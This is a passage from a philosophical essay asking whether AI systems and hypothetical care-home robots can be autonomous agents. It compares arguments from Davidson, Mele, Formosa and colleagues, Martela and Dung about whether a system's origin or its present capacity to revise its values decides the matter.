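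Davidson and Mele both think an agent's history matters, but Davidson requires a past in which the agent dealt with the things its thoughts are about, while Mele requires only that the past not contain certain kinds of manipulation. Swampman has no past, so he fails Davidson's requirement but meets Mele's. Mele accepts that if Davidson is right, Athena cannot think and is not a possible agent. He adds that we would then learn something about what agents are, but perhaps little about responsibility.

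The care-home robot is in the reverse position. Its engineers could copy its concepts from an earlier robot that had learned them by handling cups and talking to people. The concepts would then be connected to the things they are about, so Davidson would have less reason to object to them than to Swampman's. But copying the earlier robot's values in the same way is what Hakli and Mäkelä object to. We therefore cannot use a single test of origin to decide which concepts and values belong to the robot.

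### Today's systems and a more permissive view

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) discuss actual AI systems in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*. They treat autonomy as a spectrum, with a self-driving car that finds its own route at one end and some mature human beings at the other. Full autonomy requires an agent to set and rank its own goals, to have a range of worthwhile options, and to reflect critically on its values and change them. They illustrate the need for options with Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit, who can choose only whether to drink a drop of water now or later.

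Formosa and colleagues place current systems near the self-driving car. Such systems pursue objectives that people specified in advance, and they cannot critically revise the values that training gave them. Formosa and colleagues compare these systems to people who grew up under severe oppression and came to accept their oppressors' values. They do not rule out a limited form of moral agency in future systems, even without consciousness.

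Their point about critical revision is stronger than their point about preset objectives. They count a bacterium as a basic agent and describe its goal as survival, but the bacterium did not choose that goal. They can reply that it continually adjusts to its surroundings to stay alive. Their objection to AI systems would then be that the systems do not do this, not that someone else set the systems' objectives. The comparison with oppression is limited in a similar way, because some people raised under oppression later reject what they learned. Having values imposed on them did not prevent them from becoming autonomous.

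Alejandro Rosas's *The Holy Will of Ethical Machines*, published in the same 2012 collection as Matheson's paper, also defended machines whose goals come from outside. Rosas argued that people choose among possibilities they did not decide on, and that a machine with the skills for several professions could choose the one society needed most. That would be a real choice, but only of a subgoal if the machine's final goal was to serve society.

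Frank Martela's *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025) presents a more permissive view. He argues that a system has what he calls functional free will if we cannot explain its behaviour without assuming that it has goals, faces real alternatives and acts on its intentions. He concludes that the Minecraft program Voyager has it, though he does not claim that Voyager is conscious.

Martela's conditions concern only what a system does and how we can best explain it. Voyager can therefore meet them even though its overall aim came from its prompt and nothing suggests that it could have rejected that aim. Martela could largely agree with Formosa and colleagues about what Voyager can do, but they disagree about what freedom or autonomy requires.

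Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024) describes each system by a profile of features instead of setting a single threshold for agency. The features include how goal-directed the system is, how far ahead it plans, how directly it affects its surroundings, and whether it acts for reasons. Voyager might do fairly well on planning, but it affects little outside its game. Profiles make systems easier to compare, but anyone deciding whether to hold a robot responsible still needs to know how much of each feature is enough.

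### Which premises concern origin

Many of these arguments combine a claim about where an agent's values or concepts came from with a claim about what the agent can do now. The table separates these claims and applies each to the care-home robot.

| Reason for denying autonomy or concepts | Concerns | Does it apply to the care-home robot? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else installed its values (Hakli and Mäkelä) | Origin | Yes, for the values it started with |
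| It cannot shed an installed value (Hakli and Mäkelä) | Capacity | Not if it can review and drop all of them |
| Manipulators replaced values it had developed itself (Mele) | Origin | Only if the company resets it later |
| Its programming overrides its attempts to think differently (Matheson) | Capacity | Only if the engineers included such a block |
| It does not endorse the desires it acts on (Frankfurt) | Capacity | Not when it acts as it wants to want to act |
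| It has had no dealings with what its thoughts are about (Davidson) | Origin | Less so if its concepts come from a robot that learned them, and less still as it gains experience |
| People set its objectives in advance (Formosa and colleagues) | Origin | Yes at first, but not for goals it adopts later |
| It cannot critically revise its values (Formosa and colleagues) | Capacity | No |

Suppose the company installs the same values in two robots, but gives the second a block that restores any value it tries to give up. Both robots value quiet, and both discover that it makes the residents lonely. The first gives up quiet, while the second decides to give it up every evening and values it again every morning. The first seems much more autonomous, and origin cannot explain the difference because both robots got their values from the same source.

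A third robot could be just as able to review its values as the first, but have got its starting values from a random number generator. The generator is no better than an engineer at giving a robot values of its own. Yet if being designed were enough to rule out autonomy, the third robot could be autonomous but the first could not. To make its values its own, either robot would have to examine the ones it started with and change those it found reason to reject.
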